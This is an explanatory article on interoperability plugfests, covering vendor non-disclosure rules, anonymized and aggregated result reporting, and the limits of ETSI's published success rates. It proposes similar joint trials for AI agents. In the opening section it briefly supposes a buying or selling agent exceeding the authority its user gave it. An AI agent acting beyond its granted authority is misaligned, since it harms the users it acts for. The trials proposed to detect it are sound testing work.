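# Anonymized result reporting at multi-vendor interoperability plugfests, and its use for joint trials of AI agents

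## What a plugfest is and what its results consist of

A plugfest is an event where companies that have built products to the same technical standard connect them to test whether they work together. These companies, or vendors, are often competitors. Their engineers bring the products to one site or link their laboratories over the internet, pair off, and work through an agreed list of tests. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body, runs about twelve such events a year under the trademark Plugtests. ETSI says the events usually last three to five days, and it admits anything from a prototype to a commercial product, provided it implements the standard.

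Most organisers keep individual results confidential and publish only totals, so a vendor's rivals may see its product fail but its customers do not. The same arrangement might suit joint trials of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that chooses its own steps to carry out a task, such as reading messages, operating other software and placing orders. In a joint trial, agents from two or more developers deal with each other. For example, one company's agent might buy something on a customer's behalf from another company's agent. The trial would test whether the agents can complete the purchase, whether they have the same understanding of its terms, and whether either exceeds the authority its user gave it.

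Plugfests go back to the early internet. TCP and IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic, had very few implementations in the late 1970s, and their specifications were still changing. Postel (1987), in *TCP and IP bake off*, recalls that the only way to find out whether an implementation was correct was to run it against the others and argue about the outcome, and that the argument was as likely to change the specification as the program. A "bake off" in Marina del Rey, California, tested six implementations in January 1979, and another took place over the network in April 1980. The 1980 rules gave 2 points for opening a connection to somebody else's program, 30 for crashing an opponent with legitimate messages, 20 for crashing it with illegitimate ones, and 10 for the best excuse. ETSI held its first such event in 1999.

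### From test plan to test session

A car fitted with eCall, the European emergency-call system, automatically calls for help after a crash and sends a short data record that includes its position. The unit in the car has to work with the system in the call centre, and different companies make the two. ETSI's *Next Generation eCall Plugtests 2026* (2026) describes a week-long event in Ljubljana in June 2026 where vendors connected 20 in-vehicle units and six call-centre systems over a 4G test network.

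ETSI's *How to organize a Plugtest Event?* puts the normal lead time for an event at around six months. The organiser and vendors agree on the scope and write a test plan, which gives each test's purpose, starting configuration, steps, and the observations that count as a pass. Then they check that the equipment connects. For its tenth event on mission-critical communications (push-to-talk, data and video for police, fire crews and railways), ETSI (2026) had vendors spend about six weeks connecting their equipment remotely, followed by a week of trial runs that it left out of the final statistics. Several vendors still arrived with misconfigured equipment and spent test time fixing it.

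At the event, a schedule assigns each combination of products to a test session. In Ljubljana a session lasted two hours, and up to ten interoperability sessions ran in parallel. The engineers connect the car unit to the call centre, confirm that each can reach the other, trigger an emergency call, and check that the call arrives and that the centre can read the data record. If the test succeeds, they enter "OK" and go on to the next one. If it fails, they look for the source of the error with the monitoring tools and enter a failure. They can also enter "not applicable" when one of the products lacks the feature or the test network cannot support the test. Slightly more than half of the interoperability entries in Ljubljana were "not applicable". Everyone in the session has to agree on the result.

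Vendors also use plugfests to fix bugs. ETSI's *10th MCX Plugtests*, the invitation to the mission-critical event, lists debugging and early bug fixing among the reasons to attend. Schmitting, in *Approbation of new technologies and ETSI specifications in Europe using Plugtests service*, tells engineers to run tests and observe during the scheduled sessions, and to debug outside them. Ad-hoc sessions leave time for debugging. In these sessions, a pair of vendors can also repeat a test after an upgrade and revise the earlier result, or try things out privately without any record. A product that first failed a test may therefore count as a pass in the final figures, so a published pass rate describes the products after some repair.

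### Interoperability, conformance and certification

The engineers with the car unit and the call centre are running an interoperability test, which checks whether two or more products work together. They judge the result by what a user would notice. In the example test in ETSI's *Interoperability Testing*, telephone C calls telephone B, and B transfers the call to telephone A. Most of the twenty steps are actions such as dialling and hanging up, and the rest are yes-or-no questions, including whether C can hear A. C must not be able to hear A while B is still consulting A, but must be able to once B has hung up.

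A conformance test checks one product against the text of a standard. A dedicated test system takes the place of the other product, sends both the messages the standard describes and some incorrect ones, and examines the replies. ETSI's *Generic approach to interoperability testing* (2010) points out that ordinary products rarely give a tester that much control. In Ljubljana, for example, some of the planned tests required the call centre to send the car invalid content, but most of the call-centre systems had no setting for doing so.

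Two products can conform to a standard and still not work together, for instance because the standard leaves options open and the vendors chose differently. They can also work together without conforming, if both vendors misread the same clause in the same way. Schmitting warns that even if A works with B and B works with C, A may not work with C. Plugfests therefore test as many pairs as time allows, and an event with twenty car units and six call centres has 120 possible pairs.

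A plugfest differs from certification, in which a certifying body puts a product through a fixed suite of tests and, if it passes, grants a public mark, such as the Wi-Fi Certified logo on a router's box. According to ETSI's testing guide, plugfests generally lack the structured, repeatable testing that certification needs, and ETSI notes that it certified no products or vendors at the mission-critical event. A plugfest result can also be kept secret and still be useful to the engineers who produced it, whereas a certificate is useful only if customers can see it.

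### Who is at fault when a test fails

Suppose that in the telephone test B hangs up and C hears nothing. B's telephone may have cut the call off instead of transferring it, A's may not be sending sound, C's may not be playing it, or the network between them may have lost the connection. A "fail" verdict applies to the whole combination and doesn't identify one vendor as the cause.

In certification testing, the tester connects the new product to "qualified equipment", which has already been shown to work with other products, so the new product is the more likely cause of any failure. ETSI still wants every failure investigated, because the fault may lie in the network connecting the products, in which case the test has to be run again. At a plugfest, neither product has to be qualified in this way.

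The Ljubljana failures were similarly hard to attribute to a single component. In one test the call centre requests fresh data from the car during the call, and 19 of 92 runs failed. Some car units acknowledged the request and then sent nothing. But one vendor reported that its unit had sent the data, that the network had answered with a timeout and ended the call, and that the call centre had received no reply. ETSI also describes a network component that changed a label in the call centre's request to lower case. Under the internet standards a car unit should accept the label in either form, but some units did not. One could blame the unit for rejecting a valid message or the network for altering it. Someone had also reconfigured parts of the shared network during the week to add or remove message headers, which could affect many sessions at once.

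Sometimes the standard itself causes the problem. If the call centre rejects the car's data record, Releases 14 to 18 of the relevant specification have the car resend it as tones over the voice connection, but Release 19, the newest, forbids this. In the Ljubljana test the car was expected to resend the record, so a unit that complied with Release 19 would fail. A simpler case came up at the mission-critical event, where a table gave the same field the number 24 in decimal and 23 in binary. Two vendors could both follow that table exactly and build products that misread each other's messages.

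Comparing results from many sessions helps identify which product is at fault. If a car unit fails the same test with all six call centres, the unit is probably at fault. If it fails with only one, the fault may lie in either the unit or that centre. A vendor's results for the whole week therefore reveal much more than any single verdict, and could embarrass the vendor more.

Joint trials of AI agents would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse. When a buying agent and a selling agent fail to close a deal, each developer can blame the other's agent. A language model may also respond differently to the same message on a second run, so repeating the trial will not always reproduce the failure.

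### The data an event produces

The rawest data are the logs, which record the traffic between the products. They can show which device sent what, and when, so they are the best evidence of fault. In Schmitting's procedure, however, the engineers base the verdict on what they observed while operating the products, not on the logs, and leave detailed study of the traffic until the end of the session or later.

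Each session produces a report with a verdict for every test and notes on the failures. At the mission-critical event, only the companies whose equipment took part in a session could open its report, and all of them had to approve the report before it became valid. A vendor can use its own session reports to tally how often its product passed, on which tests, and with which companies.

Event totals combine the results of all vendors' sessions. The reporting software at the mission-critical event calculated them live, and ETSI let every participant see them broken down by test, test group or session. The published report gives a total of 356 test runs in 112 sessions.

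Defects that vendors find in the standard itself are a separate kind of result. ETSI published nine from the mission-critical event, with clause numbers, and began passing them to the responsible committees. One concerned a timer that appeared to repeatedly send the same permission to a device that already had it. Such findings can be published in full with little harm to anyone, because they concern the text of the standard rather than a vendor's product.

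### Confidentiality, anonymity and aggregation

Organisers can protect vendors in these data in three ways: confidentiality limits who may know a result, anonymity removes the names from it, and aggregation merges separate results into one figure. These are easy to confuse. ETSI's guidance for organisers covers all three under the heading "Strict anonymity", where it describes a non-disclosure agreement and then a report that presents anonymous results as statistics.

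Each can occur without the others. For example, a session report at the mission-critical event is confidential, because only the companies in that session can read it, but it identifies the products and lists every test separately.

ETSI withheld only the vendor's name when it reported the timeout in Ljubljana. It published a message-by-message account, not an average across results, and attributed it to "one IVS vendor" (IVS stands for in-vehicle system).

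For aggregation alone one has to look outside ETSI. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that maintains software standards, posts a table of interoperability results for products that exchange data. Each cell in OMG's *Test Results* belongs to a named pair of products and gives the number of tests passed out of the total. The cell merges many results into one fraction, but it hides neither the fraction nor the names. (Other sheets in the same file list the individual tests.)

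The distinction matters in practice because removing a vendor's name from the published report doesn't hide it from the engineers who tested with the product and watched it fail. Only a duty of confidentiality keeps them from telling others.

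## Non-disclosure rules at plugfests

Engineers at a plugfest have a contractual duty of confidentiality, usually under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that they or their employer accept before the event. Organisers may add rules of engagement, which set the other conditions of taking part, or put all the terms in one document. The terms vary a good deal. For example, ETSI lets a vendor announce that it took part, while one American test laboratory treats even the list of participants as confidential.

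### Signing before entry

ETSI's invitations to two 2026 events set the same terms. *NG112 Plugtests 2026* covers a May event on emergency calls, texts and video, and *NG eCall Plugtests 2026* covers an event on emergency calls from cars a week later. A company could take part only after a representative had signed the NDA and the rules of engagement. ETSI also waited for the signatures before inviting the company to the preparatory calls, giving it access to the event's wiki and adding it to the mailing list. Vendors could announce their attendance but had to keep interoperability results confidential. For a remote event on digital identity documents the same spring, ETSI also withheld the passwords for the testing website until the company had signed.

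ETSI uses one NDA for the whole mission-critical series, so one signature can cover several years. A company that had signed for an earlier event did not have to sign again for the tenth.

ETSI sends the NDA to companies when they register. The closest public text to it is ETSI's *Plugtests Service Contract*, a template for the outside contractors who help run events. Its confidentiality article calls vendors "Disclosing Participants" and "Receiving Participants", and cites "section 1.1" for a definition that is in Article 8.1. ETSI therefore probably copied the wording from another agreement, perhaps the vendors' NDA.

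Under that article, information is confidential if its owner marks it as confidential, says so when disclosing it, or confirms this in writing within thirty days. Everything on the wiki and the test network is confidential even if unmarked. The recipient may use the information to run tests, write test reports and fix interoperability problems in its own product. It may not copy the information or take a prototype apart to see how it works. ETSI and the vendors that performed a test jointly own its results.

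The Ethernet Alliance, an industry group for the wired-network standard, also puts its NDA in place well before the testing. According to the group's *High-Speed Networking (HSN) Plugfest*, companies had to submit the NDA by 15 October 2025 for an event in December, and planning sessions open only to signatories began in early September. David Chalupsky, an Ethernet Alliance director, explains in Lightwave's *Achieving Multi-Vendor Interoperability in Ethernet* that the companies sign a multi-party agreement, so each vendor promises confidentiality to all the others.

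BACnet International, which promotes a communication standard for heating, lighting and other building equipment, has each person sign instead. Under its *Non-disclosure Agreement Policy*, the contract is between BACnet International and the individual attendee, so neither the attendee's employer nor the vendor whose product the attendee sees is a party to it. If the attendee discloses confidential information, that vendor may have to rely on BACnet International to enforce the contract. The definition of confidential information covers everything "related to any attendee's products", from software design to research plans. It does not mention test results separately, but a failed test is information related to a product.

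### Who may watch

ETSI does not admit vendors who only want to observe. Every vendor at the two Ljubljana events had to take an active part in the testing. Otherwise a company could study its rivals' failures without letting them see its own.

Government bodies, regulators, network operators and users may observe if they sign the NDA and the rules of engagement. They are often the products' future buyers or regulators, so the observers may include some of the people from whom a vendor would most like to hide a failure. At the mission-critical event, ETSI invited observers to help choose which functions to test and to look at the overall statistics.

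Avnu Alliance, an industry group for networks that need precise timing, watches its observers more closely. Its *Plugfest Event Confidentiality Agreement for Observers* (2024) requires them to wear a badge, stay with an escort and take no photographs. It also bars them from the introductory session and any other part in which Avnu gives the vendors sensitive information.

The University of New Hampshire InterOperability Laboratory (UNH-IOL) is a neutral host with no product of its own in the test. For a plugfest on a form of Ethernet in October 2023, UNH-IOL allowed observers only if every vendor agreed in writing, a month beforehand, to a limited viewing period.

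### Announcing who attended

UNH-IOL's NDA treats the guests' identities as confidential, and all guests must approve any joint press release. The UEFI Forum maintains a standard for the software that starts a PC. Its *UEFI Technology Conference Plugfest Participant Agreement* instead lets the Forum name a company in press releases about the event unless the company objects in writing before the event ends.

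The Ethernet Alliance also publishes participants' names. *High Speed Networking December 2025 224G Plugfest Report* (Johnson, Calvin and Ran, 2026) lists sixteen participating companies "and others", but ties no result to any of them. A list of participants is harmless on its own, but an outsider can use it to see which companies an anonymous failure could belong to.

### Sharing results among participants

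The Japan Embedded Systems Technology Association (JASA) organises a plugfest for HDMI, the standard for cables that connect televisions to other devices. Vendors accept a letter of consent, the *日本プラグフェスト参加同意書*, which forbids them to reveal another product's test results, even to other participants, unless that product's owner explicitly agrees.

VESA, the association behind the rival DisplayPort connector, instead shares all results among the participants and forbids them to pass any on to outsiders (VESA, 2018). Vendors learn much more about common faults this way, but they also learn which competitors' products had them.

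The Ethernet Alliance writes two kinds of report, according to Chalupsky. All participants receive an anonymous report on the types of failure observed, and each company also receives the results for its own equipment. Similarly, UNH-IOL promises in its NDA to give each guest a table naming the products its own was tested with, and to give everyone an anonymous table.

InfiniBand is a type of fast connection between servers. Under the InfiniBand Trade Association's *Plugfest Participation and Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2022), vendors in the same interoperability test exchange their results, device settings and logs. A vendor can opt out by initialling the form, but it then receives nothing from the others. Vendors that exchange data may use it to debug their own products but not to compare them with anyone else's.

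### Telling outsiders

Most of these agreements forbid a vendor to tell outsiders about other companies' results, but they differ on whether it may share its own. The InfiniBand agreement allows a vendor to show its own results to potential customers and partners under a separate NDA. SNIA, a data-storage industry association, set a stricter rule for its cloud storage plugfest in September 2026. Participants promised not to report problems encountered by "any participant" to anyone outside the event, which, read literally, includes a vendor's own.

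The Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG), which manages the wireless standard, also restricts what a vendor may reveal about itself. Its *Member Event Participation Agreement* (2019) classifies all test results as the SIG's confidential information. Members may not use anything they learn at the event, or the fact that they took part, to advertise a product. The SIG's *Confidentiality policy* (2026) keeps such information within the membership for two years, with exceptions for advisers and legal orders.

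Anonymous results can be shared more widely. *From Plugfest to Progress* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Ethernet Alliance gave anonymized measurements from its December 2025 event to the IEEE, which was finishing the new Ethernet specification. VESA likewise keeps the right to use results in its standards without company or product names. UNH-IOL's rule gives vendors more control, because all of them must agree before anonymous data can appear in a white paper or a webinar.

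The duty of confidentiality also expires. It lasts one year from the end of the event at SNIA and two years from receipt of the information at Bluetooth SIG. It lasts three years at UNH-IOL, JASA and the InfiniBand Trade Association, and five at BACnet International, VESA and the UEFI Forum. One year may be enough for a prototype if the vendor fixes the fault before the product goes on sale, but it is less likely to be enough for equipment that stays in service for a decade with the fault unfixed.

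### OPNFV's quiet period

OPNFV, the Open Platform for NFV, was an open-source project for running telephone-network functions as software on ordinary servers. Its rules of engagement set a quiet period of at most sixty days, much shorter than any of these terms. The rules changed from one version to the next.

In a draft of 12 January 2016, OPNFV (2016) planned to send each participant the results for its own products, but warned that these results might also contain information about other participants' products. Under the draft, nobody could disclose results publicly during the event or for sixty days afterwards.

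In a second version, which has no date or draft label, OPNFV said it would publish the results instead of promising to send them to each participant. It kept the warning that the results might contain information about other participants' products, but the warning now concerned what the public might learn rather than what one vendor might learn privately about another. OPNFV didn't promise to remove vendors' names in either version. It had already mentioned an official report in the January draft, so it may have intended to publish something from the start.

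The second version also added a ban on using results for comparative marketing, so a vendor may not advertise, for example, that its product passed more tests than a competitor's. The need for this ban is clearer once results are public, because anyone could then use them to make a ranking.

If OPNFV published its report after thirty days, participants would still have to keep quiet for another thirty days about results that anyone could read. A third version of the rules, OPNFV's *Rules of Engagement*, also undated, avoids this by ending the quiet period after sixty days or when the official report appears, whichever comes first.

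After the quiet period, OPNFV "asks" people to quote only its final report and "recommends" that participants not spread anecdotes that the report cannot confirm. Only the marketing ban is binding, and it has no end date. So a vendor may not be breaking a rule if it tells a customer in the third month that a rival's product kept crashing.

### The Wi-Fi Alliance's private events and public list

The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry association that certifies Wi-Fi products, keeps its test events separate from certification. Certified products appear in a searchable public list, the Product Finder, according to the Alliance's *Membership Benefits*. The FTTH Conference's profile of the association, *Wi-Fi Alliance*, reports more than 85,000 certifications since 2000.

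The Wi-Fi Alliance's test events, called Interoperability Events, are normally open only to members. *Wi-Fi 6 and earlier generations*, the announcement of one event, encourages members to bring old and new devices, including uncertified ones. There are no pass marks or performance rankings, and the Wi-Fi Alliance does not collect details about individual devices. *Wi-Fi 6 and Wi-Fi 7*, the announcement of another event, repeats these conditions. The Wi-Fi Alliance collects only protocol problems and gaps in the tests, and discusses them with the technical groups responsible.

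An organiser that never records which device failed can't leak that information or hand it to a court. It also can't publish a pass rate or tell whether the same few products caused most of the trouble. Participants do collect their own data, so a vendor's competitors may still have notes on its failures.

Outsiders can read little about what happens at Wi-Fi Alliance events. The Alliance's *InterEvents* lists write-ups called *Interoperability Insights*, but only members can open them, and the association also reserves its test plans for members. Its website also lists a Confidentiality Policy, a No Recording Policy and a Visitor's Agreement, so the events presumably have formal secrecy rules. The public event pages don't give a time limit for such rules or a penalty for breaking them.

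Members do talk about their own experiences. In Wi-Fi Alliance's *Unlocking the power of collaboration* (2025), a director at RUCKUS Networks recalls that its equipment passed the tests but performed worse than the company wanted, so the company used the events to fix this. A Google engineer describes a fault that appeared when Wi-Fi 7 devices were used with office access points that had fast roaming switched on, but he doesn't say whose access points they were.

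### The rules compared

Dashes mark points that the texts above do not settle.

| Organiser | What a vendor may announce | Who learns individual results | Observers | Length of duty | Penalty or limit on claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | That it attended | Confidential | Public bodies, operators and users who sign | — | — |
| OPNFV | Results after the quiet period, but no comparative marketing | Public report, possibly with vendors' names | — | Up to 60 days; marketing ban has no end date | Exclusion from this and later events |
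| Ethernet Alliance | — | Each vendor receives its own; others see them without names | — | — | — |
| BACnet International | — | Attendees, for testing only | — | 5 years | None stated |
| Wi-Fi Alliance | — | Organiser records none | Members that are not device vendors may attend some events | — | — |
| Bluetooth SIG | Nothing that promotes a product | Confidential | No public access | 2 years | Exclusion from this and later events |
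| UNH-IOL | Only a press release that all vendors approve | Each vendor receives its own; others see them without names | Only if all vendors agree | 3 years | Guests not liable for damages |
| InfiniBand Trade Association | That its device is on the official list of tested products | Vendors in the same test, unless they opt out; customers under NDA | — | 3 years | No claim for lost profits |
| VESA | Nothing that promotes a product | All participants | — | 5 years | No claim for lost profits |

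### Noticing and punishing a breach

If a participant told a customer about a failed test in private, the breach would probably go unnoticed, though a newspaper story about the test would be hard to miss. None of the agreements provides for an audit of what participants do with the information, so they rely on people to report breaches. Under ETSI's contractor template, anyone who discovers that they have lost or leaked information must tell its owner immediately. Bluetooth SIG requires a member that learns of a breach to report it by email to the executive director.

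A vendor that hears a customer knows about its failure still has to identify the source. If only the companies in a session know the result, the vendor will suspect the other vendor or the organiser. At a VESA event, every participant sees every result, so any of them could have talked. Sharing results widely therefore makes leaks more likely and harder to trace.

The suspected vendor may also have an innocent explanation. The agreements generally exempt information that has become public, that came from someone with no duty of confidentiality, or that the recipient developed independently. Once the product is on sale, a competitor can buy one and repeat the test in its own laboratory. An engineer who saw the product fail at the plugfest would know which test to repeat, and the product's maker would struggle to prove that the second discovery wasn't independent.

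If the owner can prove a breach, the usual penalty is exclusion. OPNFV may remove an offender from the current plugfest and refuse it entry to later ones, and Bluetooth SIG has the same power. An observer who breaks Avnu's rules may have to leave and may be liable. Exclusion gives the injured vendor nothing. It could hurt an offender that needs access to its competitors' unreleased products, but it would matter little to one that was leaving the market anyway.

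Some of the agreements also make compensation hard to obtain. Lost sales cause most of the harm from a leaked failure, yet VESA and the InfiniBand Trade Association both rule out claims between participants for lost profits. UNH-IOL's NDA excludes a guest's liability even for direct damages. Bluetooth SIG has participants release its other members from all claims connected with the event, as far as the law allows. Taken literally, that release would protect a member that had leaked a rival's results. An injured vendor might still ask a court to order the leaker to stop, but the order would come after the customer had learned of the failure.

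JASA and the UEFI Forum allow more claims over breaches of confidentiality. A vendor that breaks JASA's confidentiality rule may have to compensate the others for their losses, although the letter of consent exempts it from almost every other kind of claim. JASA also accepts liability for its own breaches. The UEFI Forum's agreement limits liability, except under its confidentiality section.

### What an engineer remembers

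Engineers may remember what happened in a session even when an NDA bars them from repeating it. Several organisers allow for this with a "residuals" clause, which covers information that people retain in memory. VESA lets a company use such information to develop its products if the employee did not memorise it on purpose, but the company still may not disclose it. JASA's letter of consent also distinguishes between remembering by accident and memorising on purpose.

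The InfiniBand agreement is much looser. It lets participants "use and disclose" what their staff remember for any purpose, including marketing, and makes no exception for deliberate memorising. But another clause denies participants any right to disclose results about another vendor's products. If an engineer told a customer from memory that a rival's switch had failed, both vendors could cite a clause in their favour.

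A company can also exploit what its engineer saw without disclosing it. Suppose she sees a rival's telephone system drop calls when transferring them. Her company's sales staff could suggest that a customer test call transfers in its own trials, and the customer would then find the fault itself. This would break the rules of SNIA and BACnet International, which allow participants to use such information only for testing, but an outsider could hardly prove it.

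OPNFV's rules warn that participants may learn about the performance and features of each other's products, and recommend that any company uncomfortable with this stay away. BACnet International's *PlugFest Interoperability Workshop FAQs* instead say that companies need to share only what is necessary to make the products work together and diagnose any problems. A vendor can therefore keep its source code and plans private, but it can't hide failures from the engineers it tests with.

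## How an aggregate report is compiled

ETSI's tenth mission-critical communications (MCX) event took place in Sophia Antipolis, France, from 18 to 22 May 2026. More than 240 people took part, on site or from their own laboratories. ETSI's report, published on 8 June, named the vendors and their products and gave a success rate of 92.1%, but it did not link any pass or failure to a company.

The vendors brought the parts of a radio system for emergency services and railways. A client is the application on a user's handset, a server sets up and controls calls, and a dispatcher is the console in a control room. Other vendors supplied the 4G and 5G networks that carried the traffic. A typical session connected two clients, a server, a dispatcher and a network, so each verdict applied to up to five companies.

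### From verdict to total

Vendors enter their results in ETSI's Test Reporting Tool, a program that leads them through the test plan. Engineers open a session report in the tool at the start of a session. For each test, they set up the products as the plan describes, carry out the steps together, make the checks and enter a verdict. The verdict is "OK" only if every check succeeds, so a call that connects but fails one check gets the same "NOK" (not OK) as a call that never connects. ETSI asks for a comment with every NOK or "NA" (not applicable).

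A session report counts only if every company in the session has approved it. For its charts of who had tested with whom, ETSI accepted approvals until a week after the event, and it presumably used the same deadline for the totals.

A vendor can't open the report of a session it wasn't in. But every participant can see the running totals, and the vendor may be able to tell from them that the session included a failure. It can then check the event's private wiki to see which companies were there.

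ETSI compiled the public report from the wiki, finishing a first draft on 28 May, six days after the testing ended, and three more before the final version. Outsiders can check ETSI's arithmetic but not the verdicts, because they have no access to the wiki.

The totals in an aggregate report are worth checking. ETSI's (2025) report on a railway communications event in Paris in October 2025 lists 60 passes and 7 failures in 72 runs for one combination of products. The 60 should be 65, because the row and the event's total of 316 passes add up only with that figure. The report also gives two figures for the number of sessions (95 and 96) and two for the number of runs (331 and 332). None of these errors changes the 95.5% success rate by as much as one percentage point.

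### The published figures

Of the 356 test runs in the 112 sessions, 328 passed (92.1%) and 28 failed (7.9%). ETSI breaks the total down by configuration, the combination of products in the session. The table below merges some of ETSI's rows.

| Products in the session | Passed | Failed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, server and dispatcher over 4G | 146 (93.6%) | 10 | 156 |
| Clients and server over 4G | 15 (100%) | 0 | 15 |
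| Clients, server and dispatcher over 5G | 132 (90.4%) | 14 | 146 |
| Clients and server over 5G | 3 (100%) | 0 | 3 |
| Client and server linked to TETRA, an older digital radio system | 11 (91.7%) | 1 | 12 |
| Client and server with multicast, which sends one transmission to many handsets | 21 (87.5%) | 3 | 24 |
| Two servers connected to each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 328 (92.1%) | 28 | 356 |

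The two large configurations with a dispatcher account for 85% of the runs and 24 of the 28 failures, so the overall rate mostly reflects them. The other rates come from few runs. The 100% success rate over 5G, for example, comes from only three, so it is weak evidence that the next run would succeed.

The row of zeros is surprising because ETSI's summary lists connections between servers among the functions "particularly tested", and ten of the 22 server vendors had declared that they supported them. The vendors may have tried such connections during the trial runs, in demonstrations to observers, or in sessions whose reports never became valid, but the success rate includes no results for them. It also includes none from the two groups of sessions for conformance and performance testing tools, since the configurations in the table already add up to 356.

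ETSI also breaks the results down by test case. It lists 154 test cases, and vendors recorded a pass or a failure on 63 of them. The most frequently run test, 7.14.8 in the specification, had 37 runs and 7 failures, a quarter of all the failures at the event. Vendors ran test 7.14.10 almost as often, 35 times, with only 2 failures. Fourteen tests had a single run each, and counts this small make it easier to work out whose result an entry is.

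A vendor can use this breakdown to see whether others had trouble with the same test. If its client failed test 7.14.8, the vendor can see that six other runs also failed, so the specification or the test description may be part of the cause. All three recorded runs of test 9.4 passed, so a client that failed it would have been the only one.

Even a participant can't tell from that comparison whether the seven failures share a cause, because the engineers' comments on the cause of each failure stay in the session reports. The failures may also involve the same server.

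### Named participants, unnamed results

ETSI lists 22 servers, 17 clients and 12 dispatchers under their makers' names, along with the networks, handsets and other equipment. Airbus, Motorola Solutions and Samsung brought servers. ETSI also lists the functions that the vendor declared for each product, such as voice, data or video. It warns that these are the functions the vendor wanted to test, and that there may have been no session on some of them. It also names the thirteen observer organisations, which include Deutsche Bahn, the British Home Office and the American network operator FirstNet.

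ETSI then draws a chart for each group of sessions, with lines between the products. Grey lines mark the combinations that vendors had planned, blue lines those they connected successfully before the event, and purple lines those they tested during the week. ETSI greys out any product that registered for a group but took part in none of its sessions. Another chart shows which clients and servers were tested together. Under both kinds of chart, ETSI notes that a line means only that the two products were in a test together, whatever the result.

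The equivalent grid for the railway event shows that Eviden's client was tested with seven servers and Alea's with three. A railway thinking of buying the Eviden client can learn from it which companies made the seven servers, but not whether a call went through.

A missing purple line may mean that the two vendors never had a session together, or that they had one but did not approve the report in time, since the charts include only approved reports. Handsets have no purple lines because the tool could not record them.

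### What the success rate leaves out

ETSI did not count the week of trial runs before the event, but it attributes the high success rate partly to this preparation, which let vendors find and fix faults. Excluding those runs makes sense if the aim is to describe the products as they stood in late May. However, the rate therefore doesn't measure how well the products worked together when first connected, which may be closer to what a customer would experience without the vendors' engineers present.

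NA entries are also left out, and ETSI does not publish how many there were. At the eCall event in Ljubljana, NA entries made up more than half of the interoperability entries. If a server lacks video, every video test with it is left out of the calculation, although a customer who needs video would consider the result a failure.

ETSI's *Video Surveillance Plugtests* (2025) shows how much missing tests can affect a success rate. At the April 2025 event, nine organisations connected equipment that carries security-camera pictures and power over coaxial cable. ETSI counted 538 test cases, of which the vendors ran 477 and passed 381. They therefore passed 79.9% of the tests they ran, but only 70.8% of all those counted. If the other 61 tests had all passed, the success rate for all 538 would have been 82.2%.

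The missing tests were also not a random sample. One test measured the data rate with several terminals connected at once and could need up to eight samples of a product. Vendors did not run it in 11 of 19 cases, often because they lacked time or samples, and half of the 8 runs failed. Of the twelve tests in the plan, it was run in the smallest share of cases and had the lowest pass rate. ETSI could show this only because it published the number of tests not run.

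Sessions at the MCX event lasted two hours, but ETSI found that those with many vendors needed three or four, and some of them ended unfinished. A test that nobody reached counts as neither a pass nor a failure in the total. If engineers start with the basic tests, as seems likely, the ones they don't reach will tend to be the harder ones.

The vendors chose which tests to run in each session. Of the 466 test cases in the specification, which include some for railways, 63 had a result at this event, or about one in seven. A vendor that knows its product can't handle a certain kind of call may avoid the test, which would raise the success rate. But vendors also come to find bugs, so they may pick tests they expect to be difficult. They had less freedom to choose partners. From Tuesday to Thursday the tool assigned some combinations at random, while on Monday and Friday the vendors arranged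 sessions among themselves. ETSI also required each server to meet at least two different clients.

The approval rule could also bias the success rate. Suppose five companies record four passes and one failure in a session, and the company that blames itself for the failure refuses to approve the report. The total then excludes all five results, including the four passes, some of which the company's partners may want to keep. A refusal raises the event's success rate only when the session's rate was below average.

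Because results are confidential, a vendor has little to gain by refusing to approve the report of a failure, which would appear in public only as one of 29, with no vendor named. Some reports may also go unapproved because an engineer forgot. But ETSI doesn't publish the number of unapproved reports, so a reader can't tell whether their effect on the pass rate is negligible. If another 20 failures and no passes had gone unapproved, the true pass rate would have been 87.2%.

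The rule also prevents one vendor from recording a failure that the others dispute, which would make the total depend on which vendor entered its result first. Competitors who watched the test have agreed on each verdict in the published figures. A vendor that wanted to change a failure to a pass would need the agreement of everyone else in the session, though they might not object, since a pass makes them all look good.

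### What 92.1% means

The figure is the share of test runs that passed every check. It counts only runs that the vendors chose, completed and approved, and in which all the products supported the feature. It shows that vendors who had prepared for weeks could usually make the chosen functions work with their competitors' equipment, which is useful to know because the standard has so many optional parts.

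The published rate is not the probability that a particular client will work with a particular server. Popular tests and frequently scheduled products count more than others, and the 28 failures may be spread over many products or concentrated in a few. If one server had caused 20 of them, the rate would be the same, but a customer's risk of failures would depend almost entirely on whether it bought that server.

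The figure also does not measure how much of the standard works. In its July announcement, ETSI (2026) took the 92% as confirmation that the technology is maturing, and said that a high rate helps to ensure that police, fire and medical services can communicate seamlessly. The tests support that to some extent for services that share a server. Services with separate servers need the connection between servers, and the vendors recorded no runs on that connection.

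### Why rates from different events cannot be ranked

ETSI often puts the success rate in the headline of its announcement, which encourages readers to compare events. ETSI (2021) reported 97.6% for the sixth MCX event, and ETSI (2025) 83.3% for the ninth. The figure for the second MCX event comes from *Mission critical voice, video and data tests* (2018) by 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks. ETSI (2025) also announced 88% for an event on NGSI-LD, a standard for exchanging data about things such as buses and car parks.

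| Event | Date | Success rate | Tests counted | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second MCX | 2018 | 92% | 2,000 | — |
| Sixth MCX | November 2021 | 97.6% | About 1,300 | 205 |
| Ninth MCX | February 2025 | 83.3% | 174 | 146 |
| NGSI-LD | February 2025 | 88% | About 120 | — |
| Video surveillance | April 2025 | 79.9% | 477 | 49 |
| Railway communications | October 2025 | 95.5% | 331 | 95 or 96 |
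| Tenth MCX | May 2026 | 92.1% | 356 | 112 |

The rate was as high in 2018 as in 2026, and higher in 2021. This pattern more likely reflects changes in the tests than in the maturity of mission-critical products. The vendors worked from Release 14 of the 3GPP specifications in 2018, Release 16 in 2021, and Releases 18 and 19 in 2026. ETSI's test specification grew from 262 test cases after the 2021 event to 466. New companies also joined, so each event ran newer, and possibly harder, tests on a different set of products.

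Even consecutive events in the same series are hard to compare. ETSI suggested that the ninth event's rate was lower because the configurations were more complex, with more vendors in each session. That can't be the whole explanation, because most tests at the tenth event also had a dispatcher in the session, and 92% of those passed. The test networks may also have contributed, since the first lesson ETSI listed from the ninth event was the need for stable and available networks. Vendors completed only 1.2 test runs per session at the ninth event, compared with 3.2 a year later.

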